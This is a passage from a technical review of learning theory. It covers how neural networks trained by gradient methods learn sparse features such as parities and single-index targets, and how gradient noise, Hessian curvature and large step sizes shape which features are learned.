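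The population gradient also has to be weak. Suppose its size is ψ when the overlap is about 1/√d. After T steps, in units of the learning rate, the drift adds up to at most about ψT and the noise along u to about √T. The noise dominates until T reaches 1/ψ². For information exponent p, ψ is about d^(-(p-1)/2), so the overlap stays near its starting size for about d^(p-1) steps. With p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is a million steps, each on a new sample.

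The theorem covers learning rates up to about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since a typical input has length √d, a single step can be almost as long as the starting weight vector. The earlier lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues for the same count holds only for much smaller steps. The new theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss and bounded labels, so it applies to z²·exp(-z²) but not to an unbounded polynomial such as z³ - 3z.

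For two-layer networks, the result holds even when the width is a large power of d. Barzilai and Shamir also extend it to deeper networks, but this extension requires the input dimension to be much larger than the width and the gradient condition number to stay moderate. Many practical networks don't satisfy the width condition.

Gradients can also be weak because the label oscillates rapidly. If the label is sin(u·x) and u has length √d, the population gradient is exponentially small. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the loss of a two-layer network then barely changes during the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its neurons are sine waves. This bound grows faster than any power of d, but at d = 1,000 it is only about 22,000 steps. Their proof also works with any exponent below 1/2, and an exponent close to 1/2 gives a much larger bound.

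Abbe and Sandon designed an artificial network that shows why the condition on the slopes matters. SGD on this network learns parities by simulating Gaussian elimination, although no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them. The gradients of some neurons vanish at certain times, so the gradient condition number becomes infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Proofs and conjectures

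The lower bounds above hold without unproved assumptions, but each covers only certain methods. Those of Ben Arous and colleagues and of Barzilai and Shamir apply to one-pass SGD, and the query bounds apply to algorithms that can tolerate worst-case errors. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also prove a bound of d^(q/2) for methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. A faster algorithm of some other kind remains possible.

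Ruling out every efficient algorithm currently requires a conjecture, such as the one introduced earlier that learning a sparse parity from noisy labels takes about d^k time. A single neuron that processes d^(k-1) examples, with about d operations for each, performs about d^k operations. If the conjecture is true, plain SGD's running time is therefore close to the best possible for a fixed k. But the conjecture concerns only running time, so it doesn't rule out a network learning from far fewer distinct examples by using each one many times.

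AI systems have recently overturned a related assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. OpenAI published the refutation in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow explains its consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

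The refutation does not directly affect sparse parities. The new algorithm takes time 2 to a power slightly smaller than the number of variables, while checking every set of k inputs takes about d^k steps. Some bounds of a similar form did depend on the hypothesis, such as the claim that finding k mutually connected nodes among n takes time n to a power proportional to k. That claim has lost its justification but may still be true, as Fortnow points out.

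Two other sources from autumn 2026 also do not refute the parity conjecture. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) presents a faster algorithm for certain systems of noisy linear equations modulo a large prime, but parities involve equations modulo 2. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an internal OpenAI model up to 7 October, and none of their titles mentions noisy parity. Still, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had survived since 1999, so the long absence of a faster algorithm for noisy parity is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it once seemed.

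## How can training take advantage of sparsity?

In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, an ordinary gradient step on 100 samples gained nothing from only one input mattering. This problem can continue after the first step. If rotation doesn't change the distributions of the inputs and the starting weights, plain gradient descent learns a target that depends on one input no faster than one that depends on all of them. To gain from sparsity, either the training method or the data has to single out individual inputs.

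### The rotation argument

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, give an argument that covers any network whose first layer connects every neuron to every input. The later layers can have any form. It has four steps:

1. On each example, gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector w by a multiple of the input x. The size of the multiple depends on x only through the first layer's weighted sums w·x.
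2. If we rotate all the inputs and all the starting weight vectors in the same way, every weighted sum stays the same. Each update then rotates too, and the trained network gives the same predictions on rotated test inputs.
3. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated start is as probable as the original one. The network therefore performs equally well, on average, whether or not we rotate the data.
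4. If the input distribution also looks the same from every angle, rotating the data amounts to rotating the true direction. A direction with a single non-zero entry can be rotated into any other, so the expected error is the same for all of them.

The network therefore can't do better on a sparse direction than the best possible method does on a completely random one. Ordinary weight decay doesn't help, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Step 4 holds for Gaussian inputs but not for independent ±1 inputs, so this version of the argument doesn't cover sparse parities.

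Most of the error can remain after training, even without label noise. Suppose the label equals one of d inputs, and the possible examples are d orthogonal vectors. After n noiseless examples, the average error is at least a fraction 1 - n/d of the error with no training. With d = 10,000 and n = 100, at least 99% of the error remains.

This bound falls to zero once n reaches d, but Warmuth and colleagues show that the gap persists when the labels are noisy. If the noise has variance σ² and the training set repeats the d vectors n/d times, the error is at least about σ²/(σ² + n/d). For σ² = 1, this lower bound is 0.5 at n = d and still 0.09 at n = 10d.

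Classification has the same problem even without added noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers labels of +1 or -1 drawn with a probability that depends on k of the d inputs. Slightly more than d examples would be enough to recover the target if the labels were the exact probabilities. With sampled labels, any rotation-invariant method has an excess loss of at least about d/n after n examples, while a simple method that isn't rotation-invariant achieves (k log d)/n. For d = 10,000, k = 3 and n = 100,000, these are 0.1 and 0.0003, ignoring constants.

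### Weights that grow in proportion to themselves

The simple method is gradient descent on a *diagonal linear network*, which replaces each weight w_i by a product u_i·v_i and trains the two factors. The network can still only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but the weights take a different path. The gradient for u_i contains v_i as a factor, and the gradient for v_i contains u_i. If both factors start at the same small positive value, they stay equal, and

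rate of growth of w_i = 2·c_i·w_i

Here c_i is the rate at which w_i would grow in an ordinary linear neuron. Each weight grows exponentially, so a moderate difference in c_i becomes a very large difference in w_i.

In the linear example with 100 samples, c_i starts at 1 for the relevant input and at no more than about 0.4 for any other. Suppose that every product starts at one millionth. When the relevant weight reaches 0.5, the largest irrelevant weight is about 0.00025, and the cosine between the weights and the true direction is above 0.999. The ordinary gradient step gave a cosine of 0.10 from the same data. (Equal positive factors can only produce positive weights, so a target with negative weights needs a second set of products that the network subtracts.)

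When labels are noisy, the result depends on when training stops. With more samples than inputs, the ordinary neuron and the diagonal network eventually reach the same minimum, which fits the noise. Warmuth and colleagues calculate the paths and find that the diagonal network passes very close to the sparse target before continuing to that minimum. The ordinary neuron learns signal and noise at the same rate, so no stopping time gives it this advantage.

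These guarantees are for linear and logistic models. Chen and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues that extends the idea to single-index models with information exponent 1, where about k samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Warmuth and colleagues replaced the first-layer weights of a three-layer non-linear network with products. In these preliminary experiments, the first layer became sparse and additional noisy inputs did much less harm.

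### Neurons that start with only a few inputs

Another way to single out inputs is to start each neuron with only s non-zero weights, in random positions, while all its weights can change during training. If a neuron starts with non-zero weights on all k relevant inputs of a sparse parity, its Fourier gap is larger, so about s^(k-1) samples are enough to identify those inputs, instead of d^(k-1).

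Such neurons are rare. With d = 100, k = 4 and s = 11, about one neuron in 12,000 is connected to all four relevant inputs. Such a neuron needs about 1,300 samples, ignoring constants, while a dense neuron needs about a million. A wide enough network is likely to include at least one of these sparse neurons. Edelman and colleagues call them lottery tickets, after the hypothesis that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own.

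For even k and s larger than k, their theorem guarantees success with about (d/s)^k neurons and (s/k)^(k-1)·d²·log d samples. The factor d² is not part of the lottery-ticket argument, and they note that truncating the gradients would remove it. If s is a fixed fraction of d, the width doesn't depend on d, and the sample count is about d^(k+1). If s is a constant, the network needs about d^k neurons but only about d² log d samples.

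A neuron can also start with s < k inputs, all of them relevant, which leaves a smaller parity to find. For k = 4 and s = 2, one random pair in 825 contains only relevant inputs at d = 100. The number of samples then grows in proportion to d instead of d³, and the width grows as d². Edelman and colleagues prove only that one gradient step creates a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity, not that further training would select it.

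They tested how width trades off against data in about 200,000 training runs on parities, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Barak and colleagues had found little benefit from extra width beyond a modest size, but they trained their networks on fresh examples at every step, so width seems to matter more when data is scarce.

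Sparse starting weights improved the results further, and s = 2 worked best in smaller trials. In narrower networks, more data sometimes made success less likely, but this effect disappeared at larger widths.

Edelman and colleagues then tried 16 standard classification tasks on tabular data, where every column has a fixed meaning and many columns are irrelevant. For such data, practitioners often prefer random forests, which combine many decision trees and usually split on one column at a time. Wider networks almost always did better, even on small subsets of the data. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, mostly when the training set was very small, and some of the networks outperformed tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the experiments don't show that winning neurons caused the improvement.

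### Sign updates and the dead zone

*Sign descent* moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient entry. This depends on the choice of axes, so the rotation argument no longer applies, but that alone isn't enough to take advantage of sparsity. In the linear example, a sign step from zero would move all 10,000 weights equally far, and its cosine with the true direction would be 0.01, a tenth of the value for the ordinary gradient step. Adding a *dead zone*, which leaves a weight unchanged if its gradient entry is below 0.5 in magnitude, would move only the relevant weight and give a cosine of 1.

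Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, learn sparse parities using sign descent with a dead zone, which ignores gradient entries below 0.1·k! in size. Their neurons output (w·x)^k and start with weights of ±1. For this activation, the population gradient is exactly zero for irrelevant inputs and has size k! for relevant ones. The noise from one example is about d^((k-1)/2), so averaging over a batch of about d^(k-1) examples reduces the noise below the threshold.

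Weight decay does the rest. With learning rate η, each step multiplies every weight by 1 - η, so the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. In about half of the neurons, the sign update adds back exactly η to the size of each relevant weight:

(1 - η)·1 + η = 1

The relevant weights therefore stay at ±1 while the irrelevant ones disappear. In the other half of the neurons, the output weight has the wrong sign and all the weights shrink. After a number of steps proportional to log d, only the relevant weights in the first half matter, and the neurons in that half together compute the parity.

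The total is about d^(k-1) samples, compared with d^(k+1) for the full training procedure that Barak and colleagues analysed. The count is lower because the dead zone removes the small errors in the irrelevant weights. It matches the statistical query bound but does not beat it, so sign updates avoid wasting samples without making the parity itself easier to learn. Kou and colleagues also ran the method with k = 2, 3 and 4 on 8, 16 and 20 inputs and reached test accuracies of 97% to nearly 100%, but these problems are too small to test the exponent.

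Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also depends on the choice of axes, but it has no dead zone. Warmuth and colleagues find that on noisy sparse linear targets, Adam and the related method Adagrad learn the noise before the signal, following paths that curve away from the target. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a classification task with two inputs where Adam did better than gradient descent, learning a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. After the data were rotated by 45 degrees, Adam learned the same straight line as gradient descent. Whether Adam's dependence on the axes helps or hurts varies with the task.

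### Testing the inputs one at a time

Gradient descent is slow to find the true direction in a single-index model because a random weight vector has an overlap of only 1/√d with it. If the true direction has k equal non-zero entries, a weight vector that points along a single relevant input has an overlap of 1/√k. We can therefore test each input by pointing a neuron's weight vector along it and looking at the gradient.

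The signal along the true direction is about (1/√k)^(p-1), where p is the information exponent. It is spread over k entries, so each holds about k^(-p/2). The noise in each entry is about 1/√n, so the signal in the relevant entries exceeds the noise once n is larger than about k^p, up to logarithms. For z³ - 3z with d = 10,000 and k = 10, this takes about 1,000 samples, compared with about 100 million for plain one-pass SGD.

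Vural and Erdogdu (2024), in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions*, turn this idea into a pruning method for polynomial link functions. Before training, the method ranks the inputs by the size of their test gradients, counting only the largest entries of each gradient, and disconnects the low-ranked inputs. It then gives the remaining network new random weights, takes one large gradient step and trains the output layer.

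The ranking can miss the most important input when one very large entry in the true direction produces two terms that cancel in that entry's test gradient. To prevent this, the method adds an input of pure noise and tilts every test neuron towards it, which shrinks the unwanted term more than the useful one.

Vural and Erdogdu also prove a bound for correlational queries, which suggests that k^p samples are necessary when k is below √d. For methods that treat all directions alike, the corresponding worst-case number of samples is d^(p/2), or a million in the example with z³ - 3z. The result also covers directions with many small non-zero entries, if a few large entries dominate.

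### Adding noise to the weights

Chen and colleagues lower the exponent from p to the generative exponent q by combining such tests with a transformation of the labels. Their method makes many noisy copies of each neuron and averages their gradients. The copies point in nearly unrelated directions, so averaging cancels much of the gradient noise, as smoothing the loss does.

Without sparsity, the method takes about d^(q/2) samples, or about d if q is 1 or 2. This matches the statistical query bound for every q, up to logarithms. Earlier smoothing methods required knowing the link function in advance, but this one only requires knowing q, which determines the activation and a specially designed loss. In simulations with z²·exp(-z²), for which q = 4, the sample count grew roughly as d² for d between 37 and 122, as predicted.

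Adding noise to k random entries is an inefficient way to find a k-sparse direction, because two random sets of k inputs rarely overlap. At d = 10,000 and k = 10, they share an input about 1% of the time, so this approach would need about 100 times more samples than necessary. Chen and colleagues instead use d neurons and always include input j in the noise for neuron j, so for the k neurons that belong to relevant inputs, every noisy copy overlaps with the true direction. Their method keeps the k largest entries of each averaged gradient, gives the strongest result to all the neurons and repeats this once with a fresh batch.

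This takes about k^q samples. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, known k and q, and a k well below √d but at least a small power of d. A matching lower bound shows that no statistical query method with a feasible number of queries can do substantially better. Once k exceeds about √d, the bound becomes d^(q/2), and sparsity no longer reduces the number of samples if q is 2 or more.

Logarithmic factors can greatly reduce the guaranteed advantage of sparsity. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and q = 4, the powers alone give 10,000 samples with sparsity and 100 million without, a 10,000-fold advantage. With the logarithmic factors in the two theorems included, but constants still omitted, each batch needs about 2 billion samples with sparsity and 78 billion without, an advantage of about 40-fold.

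### Inputs that repeat the same information

Sparsity can also lie in the data. In single-cell biology, for example, a measurement may cover thousands of genes whose activity reflects a few underlying processes. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this with N hidden variables, each +1 or -1. The d inputs form N clusters, and each input is a noisy copy of its cluster's hidden variable. The label can be any function of the hidden variables.

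A neuron that adds up the inputs in a cluster averages out their noise, and it does this better when the cluster is larger. After one large gradient step, each neuron computes approximately a weighted sum of the N hidden variables, and the output layer can then fit the label. For fixed N, the number of samples needed grows as log² d, so going from a thousand inputs to a million raises it about fourfold. A parity of three hidden variables is effectively a parity over N inputs instead of d.

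The network has Gaussian starting weights and trains by gradient descent, so it is rotation-invariant. It can still take advantage of sparsity because the inputs vary much more along the cluster directions than along others. The theorem requires every cluster to contribute a fixed share of the signal, and the total signal to grow in proportion to d. The theorem also uses a polynomial activation and about 2^N neurons, so it is practical only for small N.

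Cornacchia and Massoulié then trained ReLU networks with ordinary SGD on parities of three hidden variables, flipping 20% of the copies. Beyond a certain d, the number of samples needed stayed roughly constant. They also classified about 12,000 blood cells into three types from their gene activity. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was nearly the same with any number of genes from 200 upwards. This agrees with the theory, but it is a much weaker test than the parity because the three types are easy to tell apart.

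### How close the methods are to ordinary training

The sample counts in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors. The rows cover different tasks, so a smaller count does not by itself show that a method is better.

| Method | Task in the theorem | Samples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | noisy linear target | d | none |
| Diagonal linear network | noisy k-sparse linear target | k | tiny starting weights, early stopping |
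| Sparse start with s > k inputs | parity | d²·s^(k-1) | about (d/s)^k neurons |
| Sign updates with dead zone | parity | d^(k-1) | batches of about d^(k-1) |
| Pruning by gradient size | single-index, polynomial link | k^p | sparse direction, k below √d |
| Weight perturbation | single-index | k^q | known k and q, k below √d |
| Gradient descent on clustered inputs | function of N hidden variables | independent of d | strong signal in every cluster |

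Wide networks are standard, and a sparse start changes only how their initial weights are drawn. It also has the best evidence on real data of the modified training methods. Pruning is common too, but practitioners usually remove small weights after some training, while Vural and Erdogdu compare gradients before training. A diagonal linear network is easy to build but unusual. The sign method resembles Adam, except that it has a dead zone and uses huge batches, and its proof depends on both.

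Weight perturbation is mainly a proof device. For a non-sparse direction with q = 4 and d = 1,000, the theorem requires about 220 million copies of each neuron, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently wide network with ordinary random weights may explore enough directions without added noise, at least when the target isn't sparse, but nobody has proved this.

Most of these methods also assume that each input has its own meaning, as the age and income columns of a table do. Edelman and colleagues point out that many layers in modern networks instead receive learned representations, such as a language model's word vectors, whose axes need not have separate meanings. A feature there may depend on a single direction that involves many coordinates, and a method that tests coordinates would then gain nothing. Correlations between the inputs could still help, because the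 clustered-input result relies on directions of high variance and doesn't require the network to favour any axis.

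## Does gradient noise influence which features are learned?

Gradient noise raises the number of samples a network needs to learn a feature. It could also affect which feature the network learns, for example by pushing the weights away from some solutions and towards others. To find out, we need to know where the noise lies in a real network and what it does there.

### Steep and flat directions

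The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every pair of weights, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Moving a distance s from the lowest point along an eigenvector raises the loss by about λs²/2. For s = 0.01, the increase is 0.05 if the curvature is 1,000 and 0.00005 if it is 1.

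In classification networks, the Hessian usually has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. The rest, often millions, are much smaller. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the *dominant subspace*, and the directions orthogonal to it form the *bulk*.

Nobody can compute the population gradient for real images or text, so in this section gradient noise means the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set (the full-batch gradient).

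### The tiny-subspace conjecture

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained several networks on ten-class image data with SGD and tracked the full-batch gradient. Almost all of its squared length soon lay in the ten directions where the loss had the highest curvature. The subspace they span changed little after about the first hundred steps.

A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, a step restricted to those ten should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

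Computing the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so the experiments on a wider range of networks used a quicker measure, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient. This cosine is near 0 for a random vector and about 0.87 for a typical vector in the dominant subspace. The measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across networks that included one trained with Adam and one fitted to a sine curve.

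Alignment was still 0.86 when the training labels were random. Random labels contain no feature that would help on new examples, so a network trained on them can only memorize them. High alignment therefore does not show that a network is learning a useful feature.

In a simple task, alignment can still come from the features themselves. In *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) study data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own mean. They prove that one-pass SGD on a single-layer network brings the weights close to the span of the class means after a number of steps proportional to d. The steepest directions of the Hessian also lie close to this span. If the clouds are tight, the error is small, and the dominant subspace then contains what the network has to learn.

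Ben Arous and colleagues also study a harder task with four clouds that no single-layer network can classify. In some runs, a two-layer network trained by SGD ends up classifying them poorly. Its weights still align with the dominant subspace, but that subspace has fewer dimensions than in a successful run. So even in this task, alignment occurs whether or not the network has found all the features.

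### Training with only part of each update

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conjecture. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs and a small transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The dominant subspace had ten dimensions for each image task and two for the sentence task.

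Each network first trained with ordinary SGD, using batches of 50, until the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length on a running average. From that point, the team continued training in three ways:

- with the full update
- with only the dominant part of each update
- with only the bulk part of each update

They recomputed the dominant directions at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the outcome.

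When updates used only the dominant part of the gradient, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. Using only the bulk part reduced the loss about as fast as the full update, although the bulk part was at most about 31% as long as the full gradient at the time of the switch. Training was far from finished at that point, with training accuracy at about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. The dominant part alone also failed to reduce the loss with a different loss function and in two standard image architectures.

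Later experiments gave similar results. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of the update separately. Rescaling the bulk part markedly changed how fast the loss fell, but rescaling the dominant part hardly did. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) tested each part alone in a method where several machines train copies of a network and regularly average them. Training on the dominant part stalled or diverged, while training on the bulk part closely matched the standard run.

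The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used bulk-only updates from the first step. Accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. Song and colleagues also observed that the largest curvature grew faster under bulk-only training. Ordinary updates seem to keep the weights out of regions too steep for the learning rate, even though this does not directly lower the loss.

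In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), training restricted to a subspace called the bulk made no progress unless that subspace was very large. This does not conflict with the result of Song and colleagues, because this bulk comes from a different matrix, which describes how the final weights depend on the initial ones.

### Why the largest part of the gradient achieves so little

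Song and colleagues traced the alignment to gradient noise. When they switched the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the dominant share of the gradient fell almost at once from near 1 to near 0, and it returned just as quickly when they switched back. Smaller batches and added random noise also increased this share.

They explain this with a loss that has only two weights:

loss = ½·(1000x² + y²)

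The loss is a narrow valley, steep along x and gently sloping along y. Each SGD step randomly adds 100xy to the loss or subtracts it, to imitate sampling noise. The learning rate is 0.0001.

Each step removes 10% of x but only 0.01% of y. Without noise, x soon becomes practically zero, and the gradient then points along the valley floor. With noise, each step also shifts x by 0.01y in a random direction. These shifts balance the 10% shrinkage when x is about 0.023y in size. The slope along x is then about 23 times the slope along y, so the steep direction, x, accounts for 99.9% of the gradient's length.

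But all the remaining progress is along y. If we keep only the x part of each update, y doesn't change, and new noise replaces whatever displacement in x the updates remove. The noise affects even the exact full-batch gradient, because it moves the weights up the valley wall, where the true downhill direction points back to the floor.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, extend this analysis to quadratic losses with many weights. If updates are restricted to a set of directions, the expected loss falls only when the learning rate is below

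2·Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²)

The sums run over the chosen directions. For each direction, λ is the curvature, c is the distance from the minimum, and κ² is the variance of the gradient noise.

In the two-weight example, when x has its typical size, this limit is 0.0001 for x and about 0.3 for y. The learning rate in use is also 0.0001, so updates along x, the steep direction, leave the loss unchanged on average and raise it when x is smaller than usual. Updates along y, the flat direction, lower the loss throughout. Deng and colleagues prove that a range of learning rates with this property exists whenever the gap between steep and flat curvatures is large enough, unless the gradient is already almost perfectly aligned with the steep directions.

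They also derive the level at which alignment settles. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, the dominant directions' share of the gradient's squared length approaches their share of the total curvature. With ten directions of curvature 100 and 10,000 of curvature 0.01, that share is 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. In their simulations with 500 weights, alignment falls, then rises and levels off, as predicted.

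The theory covers only losses with constant curvature, and it assumes that steep directions make up a fixed fraction of all directions. A real classifier may have only ten steep directions among millions. The experiments of Song and colleagues are therefore better evidence about real networks, and the formula shows how their seemingly paradoxical result can occur.

### Filtering out the noisiest directions

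*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) removes the noisy directions without computing the Hessian. It tracks the directions in which the gradients of individual examples differ most from the batch average, then deletes the part of every update that lies along them. For the usual classification loss and small batches, these directions nearly coincide with the steepest ones.

In one experiment, 100 of about 78,000 directions were removed while a small image network trained on batches of 16. At each stage, the loss was slightly lower and the accuracy slightly higher than with ordinary SGD. The same held for a larger network trained on 200 image classes, and results were similar on a text classification task.

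The benefit was larger when the gradient was also heavily compressed, as when computers exchange gradients over a slow connection. Random compression distorts a long vector more than a short one, so removing a long but useless part reduces the distortion of the rest. At a compression factor of 1,000, removing even ten or fewer directions improved accuracy. Removing many more than 100 made it worse, which suggests that useful parts of the gradient begin beyond the noisiest hundred or so directions.

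Momentum has a partly similar effect. It adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, so components that keep changing sign cancel, while steady ones build up. Song and colleagues measured this in a transformer by calculating an effective learning rate for each gradient component, which is the learning rate plain gradient descent would have needed to move equally far along it.

| Optimizer (full batch) | Learning rate set | Effective rate, dominant part | Effective rate, bulk |
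|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.664 |

Training was faster when the effective rate in the bulk was higher. This may partly explain why Adam works well, but other differences between the four optimizers compared could also account for the faster training.

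These experiments show that the largest component of the gradient can be irrelevant to progress, but none of them identifies the features that a network learned. The bulk includes almost all directions in weight space, so knowing that learning happens there does little to narrow down where a feature is.

### Large steps that bounce across a valley

The weights can also leave the valley floor without any noise. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the floor by 1 - ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots to a point further up the opposite wall. In full-batch training with a learning rate of 0.1, Song and colleagues saw the largest curvature rise to about 20, the value of 2/η, and stay near it, a state known as the *edge of stability*. The gradient again pointed mostly along the dominant subspace, and training with only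 that component of the gradient failed as before.

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that such bouncing affects what the network learns. They observed that with commonly used large steps, the weights could jump from one side of a valley to the other, so the loss stopped falling. Meanwhile, a slower random drift carried the network towards sparse solutions, where "sparse" describes the trained network rather than the task. The longer the large steps kept the loss high, the sparser the network's representations became, even without an explicit penalty on complexity.

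A model with two weights shows how bouncing can cause such a drift. Suppose the model outputs u·v, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is zero wherever u·v = 1, so the valley floor is a curve. The curvature across it is u² + v², which is about 16 at u = 4 and v = 0.25, but only 2 at u = v = 1.

With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent that starts at u = 4 and v = 0.26 settles almost where it began. With a learning rate of 0.2, it can only settle where the curvature is below 10. From the same start, the error changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.04 to about 5.8 over seven steps. The eighth step lands in a flatter part of the valley, and training converges to about u = 0.7 and v = 1.4, where the curvature is 2.4.

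An exact rule governs this movement. If r is the current error, one step multiplies the imbalance u² - v² by

1 - η²r²

In ordinary training with small steps, r quickly shrinks to zero and the imbalance hardly changes. Bouncing keeps r large, so the two factors become more equal.

This balance matters in the diagonal linear network, whose weights are products w_i = u_i·v_i. The growth rule given earlier assumed equal factors. With an imbalance of size D, it becomes

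rate of growth of w_i = c_i·√(D² + 4w_i²)

Here c_i is again the growth rate in an ordinary linear neuron. If D is large, each weight grows at a rate proportional to c_i. If D is close to zero, the earlier rule, which favours sparse solutions, applies. For example, suppose c_i is 1 for the relevant input and 0.4 for an irrelevant one, and both weights start at zero. When the relevant weight reaches 0.5, the irrelevant one is at 0.18 if D = 1, but at 0.005 if D = 0.001.

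The calculation makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but a deep network has many other ways to reduce curvature. In *DOME*, Nicolas and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum and removed movement along the noisiest directions, and accuracy did not fall. This raises some doubt about the mechanism, because we would expect accuracy to fall if good features depended on oscillating along those directions. The filtered networks might still have learned less sparse representations, since accuracy doesn't measure sparsity.

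### Fresh noise in the labels

Noise in the labels can have the same balancing effect, but only if the training program adds a new random number to the label every time it uses an example. The error r then never settles at zero, so the rule above keeps shrinking the imbalance. In a diagonal network with inputs of ±1, trained on one example at a time, every product follows this rule.

The balancing effect is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and label noise of variance 1, each step reduces the imbalance by about 0.01%, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 69,000 steps, while the weights can fit the data within a few hundred steps. Doubling the learning rate makes balancing four times faster per step but fitting only twice as fast.

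Fresh noise also moves the network among solutions that fit the data equally well. Song and colleagues cite a proof by Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) that SGD with label noise is biased toward flat minima. In the diagonal network, the total curvature is the sum of all u_i² + v_i². For balanced factors, this equals twice the sum of the absolute weights, so the flattest solution minimizes this sum.

This can make a large difference when the signal is weak. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs and 100 samples, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights spreads its weight over thousands of inputs, and its cosine with the true direction is about 0.10. The one with the smallest sum of absolute weights puts all its weight on the correct input. Noise alone could in principle move a diagonal network from a poor solution to the correct one.

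The benefit of noise depends on how the network builds its weights. An ordinary linear neuron would gain nothing, because its loss has the same curvature everywhere and no fit is flatter than another. The benefit also disappears if the noise is fixed, because the network can memorize wrong labels that never change.

### When moderate noise reduces the number of samples

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which noise reduces the amount of data needed. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on a parity of 4 out of 35 inputs. Each step used the full training set, with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. After long enough, such training no longer depends on the initial weights. The weights keep changing, but they are most often in configurations where both the loss and the weights are small.

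The network learned the parity abruptly as the dataset grew. With 100 examples, its neurons showed no alignment with the parity, and with 1,000, some aligned strongly. Ignoring constants, one-pass SGD would need about 35³ (43,000) examples, but this network used each example many times.

Göring and colleagues found that learning required fewer examples as noise decreased over most of the range they tested. The exception was near a noise strength of 0.05, where learning required fewer examples than at somewhat weaker noise. They call this the "helpful noise" regime.

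One proposed explanation for the abrupt learning uses a *mean-field* model, which replaces the influence of all the other neurons on a given neuron by an average. The model predicts a threshold below which the preference for small weights keeps every neuron close to its random distribution, and above which the data shift the weights towards the relevant inputs. It predicts roughly where learning starts, but the network then improved much faster than the model predicted.

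The simple model lacks competition between neurons. All neurons respond to the same errors, but those that happen to be better aligned with the parity receive larger updates and align further. As they reduce the errors, the remaining neurons receive a weaker signal, and weight decay dominates their updates. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons had learned the parity, with much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the others.

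The improved model gives every input its own typical weight size, which can grow if the input is useful. It matches the measured errors closely and also reproduces the helpful effect of noise. It raises the highest noise level at which the feature can still be learned. With k relevant inputs and unlimited data, the square of this critical noise level falls as 1/√(dk) in the simple model but only as 1/√k in the improved one, a difference of about a factor of six for d = 35. The proof assumes that the relevant inputs already have a small advantage, which the model then amplifies.

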